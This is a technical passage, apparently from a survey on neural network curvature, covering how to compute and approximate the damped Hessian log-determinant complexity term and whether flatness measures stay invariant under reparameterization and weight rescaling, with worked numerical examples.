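The trace approximation is accurate for the 900 flat directions but about 650 times too large overall. The error comes from the ten steep directions, where the true contribution grows logarithmically with the eigenvalue. Each steep direction adds 4.6 nats to C but 5,000 to the trace approximation.

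The parameter-count term (d/2) log n is 4,605 nats, or 4.6 nats per direction. This is correct for the ten steep directions but far too high for the other 990.

The soft rank of 55 is a count of directions, so its closeness to 77 has no significance. Half of it is the rate at which C grows with log n. It predicts that 10 per cent more data will add 2.6 nats, and the exact increase is 2.7. Over larger increases in n the soft rank itself rises, as more directions become well determined:

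| n | Complexity C | Soft rank | (d/2) log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 38.8 | 18.2 | 3,454 |
| 10⁴ | 77.3 | 55.1 | 4,605 |
| 10⁶ | 281 | 108 | 6,908 |
| 10⁸ | 818 | 550 | 9,210 |
| 10¹⁰ | 2,814 | 991 | 11,513 |
| 10¹² | 5,112 | 1,000 | 13,816 |

C grows at nearly the rate of (d/2) log n only in the last two rows, and even there it is still about 8,700 nats below (d/2) log n, because −½ log det H is 8,704. A criterion such as the BIC, which uses (d/2) log n alone, would overstate the complexity of this network at every sample size in the table.

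The largest eigenvalue is a poor proxy for C because it describes a single direction. Raising one of the ten steep eigenvalues from 1 to 100 multiplies the largest eigenvalue by 100 but adds only 2.3 nats to C. Setting the 90 middle eigenvalues to zero lowers C by 31 nats but leaves the largest eigenvalue unchanged and reduces the trace by less than 0.1 per cent. The largest eigenvalue ranks minima in the same order as C only if the rest of the spectrum rises and falls with it.

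### Hessian, Gauss–Newton and Fisher matrices

Computing C exactly takes memory proportional to d² and time proportional to d³. This is easy for the 1,320-parameter network of Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, but the Hessian of a million-parameter network takes up 8 terabytes in double precision. Methods that need less memory and time either replace H with a simpler matrix or estimate C without storing a matrix. In this table, K is the number of network outputs per example.

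| Method | Main cost | Bias in C | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | d² memory, d³ time | Rounding only | Eigenvalues at or below −α/n |
| Gauss–Newton or Fisher | As above, or (nK)³ time | Omits the curvature of the outputs | Disagreement with Hessian-vector products |
| Empirical Fisher | As above, or n³ time | Too low for confidently fitted labels | C falls as confidence rises |
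| Kronecker-factored | Two small eigendecompositions per layer | Upward from separating layers, either way from factoring | Disagreement with an exact calculation on one layer |
| Diagonal | d memory | Upward | C far above the Kronecker-factored value |
| Last layer | Cube of that layer's parameter count | Downward | C ignores changes in earlier layers |
| Lanczos quadrature | Steps × probes × one Hessian-vector product | Upward with too few steps, plus random error | C drifts with more steps or varies between probes |

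Applying the chain rule to the loss splits the Hessian into two parts. The first combines the first derivatives of the network's outputs with the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. The second combines the second derivatives of the outputs with the slope of the loss as a function of the outputs. The Gauss–Newton matrix approximates the Hessian by keeping only the first part, which has no negative eigenvalues. The second part vanishes if the slope is zero for every example, so the approximation tends to be better for a network that fits its data closely. For cross-entropy and squared error, the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Fisher information matrix.

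The Fisher matrix averages the outer products of gradients over labels that the model itself would generate. The empirical Fisher matrix uses the observed labels instead, which reduces computation by a factor of K but introduces a bias. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. The Fisher matrix weights this example by 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the empirical Fisher by 0.01² = 0.0001. If every example is like this, the empirical Fisher is 99 times too small, and C is about 2.3 nats too low for each well-determined direction. Shoham and colleagues prove more generally that the ratio of the empirical Fisher's trace to the Fisher's trace goes to zero as a classifier becomes certain of its training labels.

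Damping makes these matrices manageable even if d is huge. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, use a determinant identity that replaces a d × d matrix with a smaller one. For the empirical Fisher, stack the n per-example gradients as the rows of a matrix G, so that nH becomes GᵀG. Then

det(I + GᵀG/α) = det(I + GGᵀ/α)

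The matrix on the right is only n × n, and each entry is the inner product of two examples' gradients. The two determinants are equal because GᵀG and GGᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and each zero eigenvalue contributes a factor of 1. For Gauss–Newton, the smaller matrix is nK × nK. With 1,000 examples and ten classes, it takes 0.8 gigabytes of memory, however many parameters the network has.

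### Ignoring some of the interactions

A diagonal approximation keeps only the curvature along each weight, while a block-diagonal approximation also keeps the interactions between weights in the same layer. Neither can lower C if the original matrix has no negative eigenvalues, because the determinant of such a matrix is at most the product of the determinants of its diagonal blocks. Shoham and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, these approximations cannot lower the soft rank either. Keeping only the last layer can never raise C.

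For example, suppose nH/α is the two-parameter matrix with 100 on the diagonal and 99 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 199 and 1, and C is 3.00 nats. The diagonal approximation gives 4.62 nats, and keeping just one parameter gives 2.31 nats. In a real network, the last-layer score computed from a Gauss–Newton matrix is a lower bound on that matrix's C, and the block-diagonal score computed from the same matrix is an upper bound.

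A block for one layer can still be too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has 10¹² entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or KFAC, replaces the block with a Kronecker product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. If their eigenvalues are a_i and g_j, scaled so that the products a_i g_j approximate eigenvalues of nH, the layer contributes

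½ Σ_i Σ_j log(1 + a_i g_j/α)

The factorization treats the inputs and the gradients as if they were statistically independent, and this error can go in either direction.

Immer and colleagues warn against the damping that KFAC software often applies, which adds √α to the eigenvalues of each factor instead of adding α to their products. With α = 1, a_i = 100 and g_j = 0, the direction has no curvature and should contribute nothing. This damping replaces a_i g_j + α = 1 with (100 + 1)(0 + 1) = 101, which adds 2.3 nats.

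In language models, the interactions between layers are large. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model by random vectors, with and without the interactions between its 28 layers. Ignoring the interactions gave an average relative error of 0.94, and the cosine similarity between the two results was 0.31. Because the vectors were random, these figures imply that roughly nine tenths of the sum of squared Hessian entries lies outside the blocks for individual layers.

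A 1.3-billion-parameter coding model had a reported average relative error of 1.21. With exact arithmetic and random vectors, the average should not exceed about 1, so numerical noise probably contributed to it. Neither experiment measured the determinant, so the error in C is unknown.

### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

One can also estimate C for the full Hessian using only products of H with vectors. Write A for the matrix I + nH/α. Its log-determinant equals the trace of log A, the matrix with the same eigenvectors as A and the logarithms of its eigenvalues. If z is a random vector whose entries are independently +1 or −1, the average of zᵀ(log A)z is exactly this trace. The Lanczos method approximates zᵀ(log A)z in five steps:

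1. Draw z and divide it by √d to get a vector q₁ of length one.
2. Compute Hq₁ and record a₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁. Subtract from Hq₁ its component along q₁, record the length b₁ of what remains, and divide by b₁ to get q₂.
3. Repeat with q₂, q₃ and so on for m steps, each time subtracting the components along all earlier vectors. Put the numbers a_j on the diagonal of an m × m matrix T and the numbers b_j next to the diagonal.
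4. Find the eigenvalues θ_k of T, called Ritz values, and the squared first entry ω_k of each eigenvector. The weights ω_k add up to one.
5. Estimate C as (d/2) Σ_k ω_k log(1 + nθ_k/α), and average the result over several random vectors, or probes.

The Ritz values and weights don't depend on α, so a single run gives C for every prior precision at the same point. Researchers have long used this procedure to plot Hessian spectra, and *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) explains it for a machine-learning audience. Such plots blur each Ritz value with a Gaussian, which can move eigenvalues near zero above α/n, so the sum in step 5 should use the unblurred values.

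The estimate is too high when there are too few steps, provided the eigenvalues of A are positive and the arithmetic is exact. For the 1,000-parameter spectrum and a typical probe, one step uses only the average eigenvalue and gives 2,308 nats. Two steps separate the steep directions from the others and give about 89. Three steps give the correct 77, because the spectrum has only three distinct eigenvalues. A real spectrum is nearly continuous and needs many more steps, so one should increase m until the estimate stops changing.

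The random probes add a separate error. In the example, the estimate from a single probe has a standard deviation of about 21 nats if the eigenvectors are spread over many weights, and averaging 100 probes reduces it to about 2. *A Range-Deflated Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature Method for Large-Scale Log-Determinant Estimation* (2026) reduces this error by treating the dominant directions separately and using random probes for the rest. Computing the example's ten steep directions exactly would reduce the single-probe standard deviation to about 5 nats.

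Most of the computing time goes to Hessian-vector products. Granziol and Juarev compute each one from the difference between two gradients, so 10 probes of 100 steps each require 1,000 products, or 2,000 gradient evaluations over the chosen data. On eight GPUs, one product for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 22 seconds with a batch of 80 sequences. At that speed, all 1,000 products would take about six hours for a single batch.

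Memory can be a tighter limit. Subtracting the components along all earlier vectors requires storing those vectors. For the 1,200 steps that Meterez and colleagues ran on a 168-million-parameter model, they take up about 800 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Granziol and Juarev found that storing the vectors in 16 bits hardly changed the spectrum of a small language model. Without the subtraction, rounding errors produce "ghost" copies of eigenvalues that the method has already found. *HessFormer* cites these ghost copies as the reason for stopping at ten steps.

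The products need more precision. According to Granziol and Juarev, the typical error of a product is about 10⁻⁵ with 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² with the 16-bit format bfloat16. In the example, α/n is 10⁻⁴, so the bfloat16 error could hide all 90 middle eigenvalues.

Zhang and Spall (2026), in *Estimating Hessian Log-Determinants without Forming the Hessian Matrix*, apply the method when loss values are available but gradients are not. In an example with 3,002 parameters, their estimator had a relative error below 1 per cent and used 65 per cent less peak GPU memory than a basic estimator that forms the whole matrix. They assume that the Hessian is positive definite.

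Lanczos quadrature does much worse on a large undamped matrix. In *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*, Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) tested it on the neural tangent kernel of a ResNet-50 image classifier. This kernel is a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs, and it has 500,000 rows for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with ten outputs each. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the Gauss–Newton matrix for squared error, up to a constant factor.

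| Method | Relative error | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation in blocks | 0 (reference) | 8.8 days | $364 |
| Lanczos, 100 steps and 104 probes | 55% | 1.8 days | $83 |
| Extrapolation from 500 images | 4% | 1 minute | $0.04 |
| Extrapolation from 5,000 images | 0.02% | 1.5 hours | $4 |

The extrapolation assumes that the determinant follows a power law in the number of images. Lanczos quadrature probably failed because the largest eigenvalues of such kernels are more than 10¹² times the smallest, and the logarithm magnifies errors in the small ones. Ameli and colleagues also found that converting these kernels from 64 to 32 bits can turn small eigenvalues negative. Damping limits the range of eigenvalues. In the 1,000-parameter example, the eigenvalues of H differ by a factor of 10⁸ and those of I + nH/α by a factor of 10⁴. The 55 per cent error therefore does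 not apply to C, but it is a good reason to test the estimator on a smaller problem with a known answer.

### Damping or discarding small eigenvalues

Some authors make the log-determinant finite by truncation, leaving small eigenvalues out of the sum. Smith and Le propose this for points that are not local minima, keeping only the terms of ½ Σ log(λ_i/α) with λ_i ≥ α. Because their λ_i equals nh_i + α, this removes exactly the directions with negative h_i. For the example spectrum, it removes no terms and gives 77.3 nats.

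Setting λ_i = nh_i gives a different score. The 900 flat directions drop out, the 90 middle ones contribute log 1 = 0, and the sum is 46.1 nats. If λ_i is instead h_i, the eigenvalue of the average loss, only the ten steep directions remain, and the score is zero because log(1/1) = 0.

Zhang, Saxe and colleagues instead set the cut-off at the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue and sum the logarithms of the remaining h_i, without α. The example has no negative eigenvalues, but suppose that numerical errors add one. Its magnitude sets the cut-off:

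| Cut-off on h_i | Eigenvalues kept | ½ Σ log h_i | ½ Σ log(nh_i/α) | ½ Σ log(1 + nh_i/α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | −8,704 | −4,099 | 77.29 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 | −414 | 46.1 | 77.24 |
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 0 | 46.1 | 46.05 |

The third column, which uses the rule of Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, changes by thousands of nats although the loss surface is the same. A noisier calculation discards more small eigenvalues, each of which has a negative logarithm, so the minimum looks sharper. The first value in the fourth column implies a posterior with e^4099 times the volume of the prior, which is impossible for a posterior that takes that prior into account.

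Raising the cut-off to 10⁻⁶ removes only 0.04 nats from the damped sum, but raising it to 10⁻³ removes 31 nats. Truncation is safe if the discarded eigenvalues are well below α/n and few enough in number. Together they contribute at most n/(2α) times their sum to the total. If there were a billion eigenvalues of 10⁻⁸ instead of 900, the cut-off at 10⁻⁶ would remove 50,000 nats.

The choice of the damping α can change the ranking of two minima. A second minimum with 12 eigenvalues of 1 and 988 of zero has a complexity of 55.3 nats at α = 1, lower than the example's 77.3. At α = 100 the second minimum has the higher complexity, 27.7 nats against 23.5, because under the stronger prior the example's 90 middle directions add almost nothing. A score with an α chosen for numerical convenience is therefore not the free energy of the trained model. The α in C should match the weight decay in training,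 or a paper should report the ranking for a range of α values.

### Jia and Su's Fisher determinant

In *Information-Theoretic Local Minima Characterization and Regularization*, Jia and Su (2020) measure minima by the undamped log-determinant of the observed Fisher information, where a lower value indicates a better minimum. At the minima they consider, this matrix equals the Hessian. They assume it is nonsingular and argue that skip connections and normalization layers remove the usual causes of zero eigenvalues.

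That assumption can't hold for the matrix Jia and Su compute from data. With one gradient per example, n examples give at most n nonzero eigenvalues, and a modern network has far more parameters than training examples. They therefore imagine a training set with as many examples as parameters and use small samples to estimate the eigenvalues its matrix would have. They draw a random subset of N′ training examples, compute the gradient of each example's loss, and form the N′ × N′ matrix of inner products between these gradients. Their measure is the log-determinant of this matrix, averaged over many subsets.

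The calculation takes little compute because it needs only first derivatives and a small determinant. But recovering the log-determinant of the imagined full matrix requires multiplying the average by d/N′ and adding a constant. With a million parameters and subsets of 100 examples, the factor is 10,000, so an error of 1 nat in the average becomes an error of 10,000 nats. Jia and Su omit the factor and the constant when they compare minima of the same network, which is reasonable for a ranking. Their result is therefore not a term of the free energy and cannot meaningfully be added to nL_n.

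The measure also depends strongly on how well the network has fitted its labels. Halving every gradient divides the determinant by 4^(N′), which lowers the measure by 139 nats for a subset of 100. Longer training can shrink the gradients by making the classifier more confident, without changing any predicted label. Jia and Su compared networks with very similar training losses, and in one test they rescaled the outputs first. In those comparisons, the measure followed test error. A later section discusses this result with the other evidence on generalization.

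They also derived a training penalty from the measure, replacing the determinant with the trace. Minimizing a product of eigenvalues mainly shrinks the smallest ones and can drive them to zero, because the derivative of ½ log h is 1/(2h), which grows without limit as h approaches zero. The derivative of ½ log(1 + nh/α) never exceeds n/(2α) for nonnegative h, so damping would also have kept the penalty bounded as h approaches zero.

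### Choosing priors and architectures

The free energy with C in it can select a prior precision without a validation set. A small α makes C large, and a large α increases the penalty (α/2)‖ŵ‖². Holding ŵ and H fixed and setting the derivative with respect to log α to zero gives MacKay's condition

α‖ŵ‖² = soft rank

In the example, if the squared length of the weight vector is 20, the next value of α is 55.09/20, or about 2.75. The new α changes the soft rank, the weights and the Hessian, so one repeats the calculation until α converges.

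MacKay retrained the network after each update. In 2021, Immer and colleagues made the method practical for larger networks by updating the prior during training. In their image experiments, they computed an approximate C every ten epochs and then took 100 gradient steps on the evidence to adjust a separate prior precision for each layer. With KFAC, training took about twice as long as usual. They avoided batch normalization, which conflicts with a Gaussian prior, and treated the current weights as a minimum even though training had not finished.

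The method of Immer and colleagues matched or beat cross-validated Bayesian methods on six of eight small regression data sets. On one of the other two, which describes yachts, the full Gauss–Newton matrix led to worse hyperparameters than the less exact KFAC, with a test loss of 5.89 against 1.48. A cross-validated Laplace method reached 1.01. Immer and colleagues also used the final evidence to rank about 40 architectures on each of three image data sets, and the ranking agreed closely with test accuracy on two of them.

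Their results also show why scores from different approximations should not be ranked together. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the log evidence per example was −0.967 with KFAC and −1.359 with a diagonal empirical Fisher. Over 50,000 examples the gap is about 19,600 nats, although the test accuracies were nearly equal, at 80.5 and 80.2 per cent. The two versions also trained with different priors, so the choice of matrix may not explain the whole gap.

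*laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for Laplace approximations, also shows that the best curvature approximation can depend on which hyperparameters one fits and how one searches for them. With the prior selected by its evidence in a grid search, the diagonal approximation gave the lowest prediction loss of four approximations, 0.77. With both the prior and the noise level fitted by gradient descent, the diagonal gave the highest loss, 2.24, and the last-layer approximation gave the lowest, 0.48. These results use a linearized network for prediction.

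### Language models

At language-model scale, Laplace evidence has so far involved selected layers and heavily simplified matrices. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to trained models that route each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The method uses KFAC to approximate the curvature of the second linear layer in each expert, then reduces both KFAC factors to a low rank r, so that the determinant involves an r² × r² matrix. For a layer with 4,000 inputs, 4,000 outputs and r = 10, this matrix is 100 × 100, instead of having 16 million rows. The method then chooses the prior precision that maximizes the resulting evidence.

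The omitted directions enter the determinant as if the data gave no information about them. If the low-rank factors keep the largest eigenvalues, omitting the rest lowers C relative to full KFAC. The score also excludes all the other layers, so it can be used to tune a prior for the selected weights but does not measure the flatness of the whole model.

Studies of whole models have computed other functions of the spectrum. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* uses Lanczos quadrature to estimate the trace of H^½ for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. This trace is less sensitive than the log-determinant to eigenvalues near zero. Granziol and Juarev estimated spectra for models of up to 120 billion parameters but did not report a log-determinant.

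The ten Lanczos steps run on the largest model would not have been enough for a usable estimate of C. Ten Ritz values must represent 120 billion eigenvalues, and nearly all the weight may fall on one or two Ritz values near zero. Suppose a Ritz value θ with 99 per cent of the weight gives nθ/α = 0.1 when the correct value is 0.01. The estimate of C is then about 5 billion nats too high. The large negative eigenvalues in this model's spectrum could also leave C undefined.

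## Testing the measure under a change of parameters

Curvature depends on the units used to measure the parameters. If a weight of 0.005 is recorded as 5 in units of one thousandth, the curvature along it falls by a factor of a million, although the network makes the same predictions. The log-determinant term therefore changes with the choice of parameters, but the prior term changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the free energy stays the same.

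### The rule at a minimum

Write the old parameters w as a smooth, invertible function of new parameters ψ. Let J now stand for the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂w_i/∂ψ_j. A given network has the same loss in both coordinate systems, and differentiating that loss twice with respect to ψ gives

H_ψ = JᵀH_wJ + Σ_k g_k ∇²w_k

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to w, and ∇²w_k contains the second derivatives of w_k with respect to ψ. At a minimum g is zero and only the first part remains, as Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, point out. Taking determinants gives

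log det H_ψ = log det H_w + 2 log |det J|

Where the gradient is not zero, the second part remains, and even the sign of an eigenvalue can depend on the coordinates.

The prior must give each region the same probability in both systems, so its density at a point changes from φ(w) to φ(w)|det J|. The coordinate change therefore adds log |det J| to ½ log det H and subtracts it from −log φ, which leaves their sum unchanged. The other terms of the expansion do not depend on the coordinates. An expansion around the minimum of the training loss thus has the same value, and the same error, in every smooth coordinate system.

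When we compare two minima, the shift in the log-determinant cancels if |det J| is the same at both, as it is for any linear change of units. Such a change can still reverse the order of the traces. Suppose two minima have diagonal Hessians with entries (4, 1) and (1, 3), so the first has the larger trace, 5 against 4. Doubling the unit of the second weight multiplies the second entry by four. The traces become 8 and 13, so the second minimum now has the larger one, while the determinants go from 4 and 3 to 16 and 12, which keeps their ratio the same.

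### The coin in log-odds

For the coin with 30 heads in 100 tosses, we can replace the probability of heads θ with the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), the quantity a logistic classifier computes. The Jacobian is θ(1 − θ), or 0.21 at the minimum. There, the curvature falls from 4.762 to 4.762 × 0.21² = 0.21, and the density of the uniform prior falls from 1 to 0.21.

| Term | Probability θ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
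| Loss term | 61.086 | 61.086 |
| ½ log n | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| ½ log h | 0.780 | −0.780 |
| −½ log 2π | −0.919 | −0.919 |
| −log prior density | 0 | 1.561 |
| Total, before rounding the terms | 63.250 | 63.250 |

Anyone who changed the curvature but left the prior density at 1 would get 61.690, and the evidence would be 4.8 times too large.

A nonlinear change like this one can also reverse a ranking by curvature. A coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses has a curvature of 4 in θ and 0.25 in log-odds. The coin with 30 heads therefore has the sharper minimum in θ (4.76 against 4) and the flatter one in log-odds (0.21 against 0.25).

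### The peak of the posterior moves

Many calculations expand around the peak of the posterior density instead of the minimum of the loss, and that peak depends on the coordinates. For the coin, the peak in θ is at 0.3. In log-odds, the prior density gains a factor of θ(1 − θ), which has the same effect as one extra head and one extra tail and moves the peak to 31/102, or 0.304. Laplace's method at that peak gives 63.260, while the exact value is 63.257. With three heads in ten tosses, the estimates are 7.121 in θ and 7.210 in log-odds, on either side of the exact 7.185. The evidence is an integral over all parameter values, so it doesn't depend on the coordinates, but Smith and Le acknowledge in a footnote that the Laplace approximation to it can.

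Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, found a larger discrepancy in a neural network that they trained with ordinary weights and then rewrote with weight normalization, which expresses a weight vector as a length times a direction. The estimated log evidence changed from −212.7 to −227.1, although the loss term was −143.4 in both cases. Weight normalization adds parameters without adding degrees of freedom, so a formula that treats them all as ordinary parameters gives a different answer. The paper's formula also has the wrong signs on its 2π and determinant terms, so the gap of 14.4 nats is evidence that the naive calculation depends on the coordinates, but not a reliable measure of how much.

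To keep the peak at the same network, Kristiadi and colleagues define density relative to a volume that they transform along with the coordinates.

### Two weights and one function

Dinh and colleagues also raise an objection that does not depend on changing coordinates. Rescaling one layer of a ReLU network and compensating in the next layer moves the network to a different point in the same parameter space without changing its function.

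The smallest example is the model f(x) = abx, with two weights, a and b, and a target of ab = 1. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². At any point where ab = 1, the Hessian H of the loss has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), with eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. The nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the model computes the same function at both points. The other eigenvalue is zero because the loss does not change along the curve ab = 1, so log det H is minus infinity at both points.

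Rescaling can raise more of the Hessian's eigenvalues in larger networks. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has m weights, Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can push at least r − m eigenvalues above any chosen limit. They also consider a sharpness measure that takes the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Rescaling can shrink one layer's weights so much that setting them all to zero stays within that distance. With those weights at zero, the network's output is constant and the loss is usually high.

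These results show that sharp copies of good networks exist, but not that training reaches them. In the two-weight model, gradient descent with very small steps changes a² and b² at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. A run that starts with two small weights therefore ends near a = b = 1 or a = b = −1. A run can end at a = 10, b = 0.1 only if a² − b² is 99.99 at the start. So flatness could still correlate with test error among networks that share an initialization scheme, even though curvature alone does not determine how well a function generalizes.

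### The area around the curve

In the two-weight model, the low-loss region around the sharper point is no smaller than the one around the flatter point. The band where ab lies between 0.8 and 1.2 is about one-seventh as wide at a = 10 as at a = 1, but the same proportional change in a/b covers about seven times as much of its length. With p = ab and t = ½ log(a/b), the area element da db equals dp dt, so the band has an area of 0.4 per unit of t everywhere.

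Using a ball of fixed radius hides this equality. The ball covers about one seventh as much of t around the point with a = 10 as it does around the flatter point, and log 7.07 = 1.96 nats is exactly the difference in ½ log(a² + b²) between the two points. The flatter point's apparent advantage comes from measuring distance in the original weights.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, calculate the area of the part of the band that straight lines from a minimum can reach without leaving the band. Their formula gives an area of 0.679. The area is the same for every value of a because the map from (a, b) to (ca, b/c) sends straight lines to straight lines, preserves area and maps the band onto itself.

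Fan and colleagues are unsure whether the result extends to higher dimensions. For whole layers, the answer follows from the Jacobian determinant in Dinh and colleagues' paper. Multiplying a layer's n₁ weights by c and dividing the next layer's n₂ weights by c multiplies every volume by c^(n₁−n₂), so a finite volume is unchanged only if the two layers have the same number of weights. With 784 inputs, 256 hidden units and 10 outputs, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's multiplies the volume by 2^198,144. In most of their experiments, Fan and colleagues compensate for this by scaling random displacements to the size of the layer's weights.

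Without the straight-line restriction, volume cannot distinguish between minima. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected low-loss region around any minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero.

### Moving the prior along with the weights

In *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, Zhang, Saxe and colleagues reply that their entropy is invariant to reparameterization because it uses the determinant of the Hessian. The coin is a counterexample, because reparameterizing it changes the sign of its log-determinant term. The claim holds only when |det J| is 1, as for a rotation of the axes. In practice, Zhang and colleagues leave out zero eigenvalues, but this does not make the entropy invariant either. In the two-weight model, the remaining term is 0.35 at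 a = 1 and 2.30 at a = 10.

Smith and Le reply that rescaling the weights also requires rescaling the regularization coefficients, because otherwise the model changes. The evidence depends on the ratio of the curvature to these coefficients, so the two changes cancel. The table shows a test of this on the two-weight model with 10,000 examples, using the damped complexity C = ½ log det(I + nH/α) from the previous section. When the two weights have different prior precisions, a diagonal matrix of those precisions replaces α.

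| Weights a and b | Prior precisions | Weight-decay penalty | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.0 | 4.95 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 50.0 | 6.91 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 0.01 and 100 | 1.0 | 4.95 |

The third row, which uses the transformed prior, matches the first. This supports Smith and Le's claim for a true change of coordinates, though their formula needs a separate prior precision for each weight when the weights are rescaled by different factors.

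The second row keeps the original prior, which is the relevant case for comparing two networks trained with the same weight decay. The larger weights raise the score by 51 nats, 49 from the penalty and 2 from the curvature. This difference is legitimate because the prior assigns much less probability to weights of that size. But the point with larger weights is not a minimum of the penalized loss, and continued training would move it along the curve towards equal weights. Weight decay therefore selects one of infinitely many scales, and the free energy depends on which one it selects.

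### Multiplying curvature by the size of the weights

Some researchers instead build a measure that has the same value at every rescaled copy. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, choose one layer with weight matrix W and define its relative flatness as

κ = Σ_{s,s'} ⟨W_s, W_s'⟩ tr(H_{s,s'})

W_s is the row of weights leading to output unit s, and H_{s,s'} contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to rows s and s'. A lower κ means a flatter minimum. In the two-weight model, with b as the chosen layer, κ equals b² × a², which is 1 everywhere on the curve.

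Rescaling whole layers leaves relative flatness unchanged. So does rescaling individual units, except those that feed the chosen layer. For example, suppose two features of average square 1 enter a single linear output through weights of 1, with the same squared-error loss as before. Then κ is (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises κ to (0.01 + 1) × (100 + 1) ≈ 102.

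Petzka and colleagues remove the exception by first dividing each feature by its spread over the training sample. They call this spread the variance in their theorem, but the invariance requires the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the feature.

*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) extends relative flatness to a final convolutional layer whose outputs are averaged over the image and passed to a softmax. It derives an exact formula for the Hessian trace in this architecture. With 30 images and 50 filters, the paper's method took 0.005 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for automatic differentiation.

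The paper describes its measure as invariant to rescaling individual units. But the measure multiplies the total size of each filter by the total size of the input features, so rescaling a single input channel changes it unless the channels are standardized first. The original measure has the same exception.

Their definition also drops the terms of κ that combine two different classes. As a result, adding the same vector to every class's weights can change the measure, even though it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Take two equally probable classes with weights 1 and −1 and a single feature equal to 1. The full κ is 1, and the same-class terms sum to 0.5. After adding 10 to both weights, κ is still 1, but the same-class sum is 50.5. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) identifies this failure in flatness measures used to certify robustness, and repairs it by taking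 the lowest value over all such shifts. In the example, this gives 0.5 again.

### Using products of weights as coordinates

In the two-weight model, the product ab determines the function, and the loss has a curvature of 1 with respect to ab wherever ab = 1. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Yi, Meng and colleagues, 2019) generalizes this by replacing the weights with products of weights along paths from input to output. The products along a smaller set of "basis paths" determine the rest. The number of basis paths equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, so each hidden unit's rescaling symmetry removes one coordinate. Positive rescaling of units does not change any flatness measure computed from these products.

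The choice of basis paths is still a choice of coordinates. A network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs has four paths, and the product of two of the path values equals the product of the other two. Any three nonzero values determine the fourth, but the curvature depends on which three are the coordinates.

Other work treats equivalent parameter settings as a single point in a smaller space, called a quotient. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that flatness has no intrinsic meaning until one removes the symmetry directions. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness on a quotient that accounts for rescaling and permutation of hidden units. Taking the quotient removes the zero eigenvalues that come from symmetry, but measuring curvature on the quotient still requires a definition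 of distance.

### Supplying a metric

A Riemannian metric defines the length of a small step through a positive definite matrix G at each point. Under a change of coordinates, G becomes JᵀGJ, the same rule that H follows at a minimum. The eigenvalues, trace and determinant of G⁻¹H are therefore the same in all coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues show that this invariance holds for any metric, including the Euclidean one, provided one transforms the metric along with the parameters. Dividing det H by the square of a prior density also gives an invariant quantity, because the density changes by the same factor as √(det G).

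This covers changes of coordinates but not moves to a rescaled copy, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work. With the Euclidean metric at both points, the two-weight model still has an eigenvalue of 2 at one point and 100.01 at the other.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information as the metric and presents a proof that the resulting sharpness does not change under smooth maps that preserve the network's function. Kristiadi and colleagues point out, however, that the Fisher matrix of an overparameterized network is singular and therefore not a valid metric. Adding a damping term makes the matrix invertible, but it also makes the sharpness depend on the scale of the weights again, unless one rescales the damping too.

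Requiring invariance also does not determine which metric G to use. For the coin, G⁻¹H is 4.762 if G is 1 in θ, 0.21 if G is 1 in log-odds, and 1 if G is the Fisher information. All three values are invariant, but the Fisher value is 1 for any proportion of heads, so it cannot be used to distinguish sharp minima from flat ones.

The table shows which changes leave each measure unchanged. The first two columns of results cover moving to a rescaled copy of the point in a ReLU network, and the last covers describing the same point in new coordinates.

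| Measure | Rescaling a layer | Rescaling one unit | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace or largest eigenvalue | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| ½ log det H | Undefined | Undefined | Changes unless det J is ±1 |
| ½ log det H − log φ | Undefined | Undefined | Unchanged if the prior is transformed |
| Complexity C with fixed weight decay | Changes | Changes | Changes |
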